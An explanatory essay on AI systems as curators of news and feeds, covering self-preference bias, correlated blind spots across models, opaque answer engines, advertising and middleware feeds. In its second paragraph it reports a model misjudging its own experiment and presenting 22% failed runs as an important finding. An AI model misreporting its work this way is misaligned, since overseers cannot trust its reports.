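AI curators increasingly have to choose between human-made and AI-made items, and they may not be impartial. Models tend to overrate their own output, a bias called self-preference, which matters most where that output is weak. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November 2026 on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

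*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra misjudged its own work. The model ran an experiment on other models but set their limits so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In general, AI did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgement.

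Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it. One possible reason is that models rate text higher when it is more predictable to them, and their own text is the most predictable. In a 2025 study by Walter Laurito and colleagues, models also chose AI-written product descriptions over human ones more often than people did. If answer engines share this preference, a business that lets AI rewrite its pages will gain readers even if the pages get no better.

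### The case for and against AI curators

AI curation is cheaper than human editing. Participants in the X experiment each viewed an average of 158 posts a day, or nearly 200,000 a day between them, and no research budget would have covered paying editors to read those posts within seconds. A model can also explain a medical paper to the same person as many times as they ask, or search in a language they don't know.

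The most attractive possibility is a curator that follows a reader's own instructions, such as "more about my town, less outrage, and tell me when a study contradicts what I believe". Clicks are a poor substitute. In a 2023 experiment on Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that ranking by engagement promoted angry posts about political opponents, and that people did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by what people said they wanted reduced the anger but also the number of posts from the other side, so following readers' stated wishes can narrow what they see.

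Shared errors are the most serious objection. Suppose five newspaper editors each miss one important story in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss the same story about once in 3,000. If five news apps run on the same model, they could all miss the same one story in five, and readers couldn't detect the omissions by comparing the apps. Answer engines already tend to cite the same websites. Allaham and Diakopoulos measured how unevenly four of them spread their citations across websites and found a score of 0.68, on a scale from 0 (all sites are cited equally) to 1 (one site gets every citation).

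AI curators also make choices that readers can't see. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page, so critics can point to what it left out. An answer engine writes a new reply for each person and shows only a fraction of what it found. Advertising makes this more worrying, for the reasons Brin and Page gave in 1998. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said they would not influence its answers, but outsiders have no easy way to confirm that.

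A few firms decide what AI answer engines and AI-ranked feeds show people. A change to AI Overviews can alter what 2 billion people read by the next morning, and no newspaper owner ever reached more than a small fraction of that audience. The firms could use this power well, perhaps by demoting hostile posts before an election, but the objection is that nobody outside them has a say in how they use it.

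### Curators that users choose

One remedy is to separate the ranking of a feed from the platform that hosts it. In 2020 a Stanford University group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed letting outside companies or charities do the ranking, through services it called middleware. A user might have a church, a newspaper or a scientific society rank posts on Facebook. The social network Bluesky has offered a similar choice since 2023, and its users can subscribe to thousands of feeds built by other people.

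Large platforms give users limited control over their feeds. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to provide at least one feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. In December 2025 Instagram began letting some users see and edit a list of topics it had inferred they liked. These users have some control over which subjects they see, but Instagram still decides which posts on a subject to show first.

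Middleware has its own problems. A service that ranks a feed has to read it, including posts that friends meant for a small circle. Somebody also has to pay for the computing, and a free service may turn to advertising. Partisans could choose curators that make them angrier, and the second half of the X experiment shows that ranking can have this effect. If most of the services run on the same two or three models, they will have much the same blind spots, even if users have many services to choose from.

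Most people may never choose a feed, so the default will probably matter more than the alternatives. Google evidently expected similar behavior from search users when it paid to be the default search engine. Alternative feeds would still give researchers and critics something to compare the default with.
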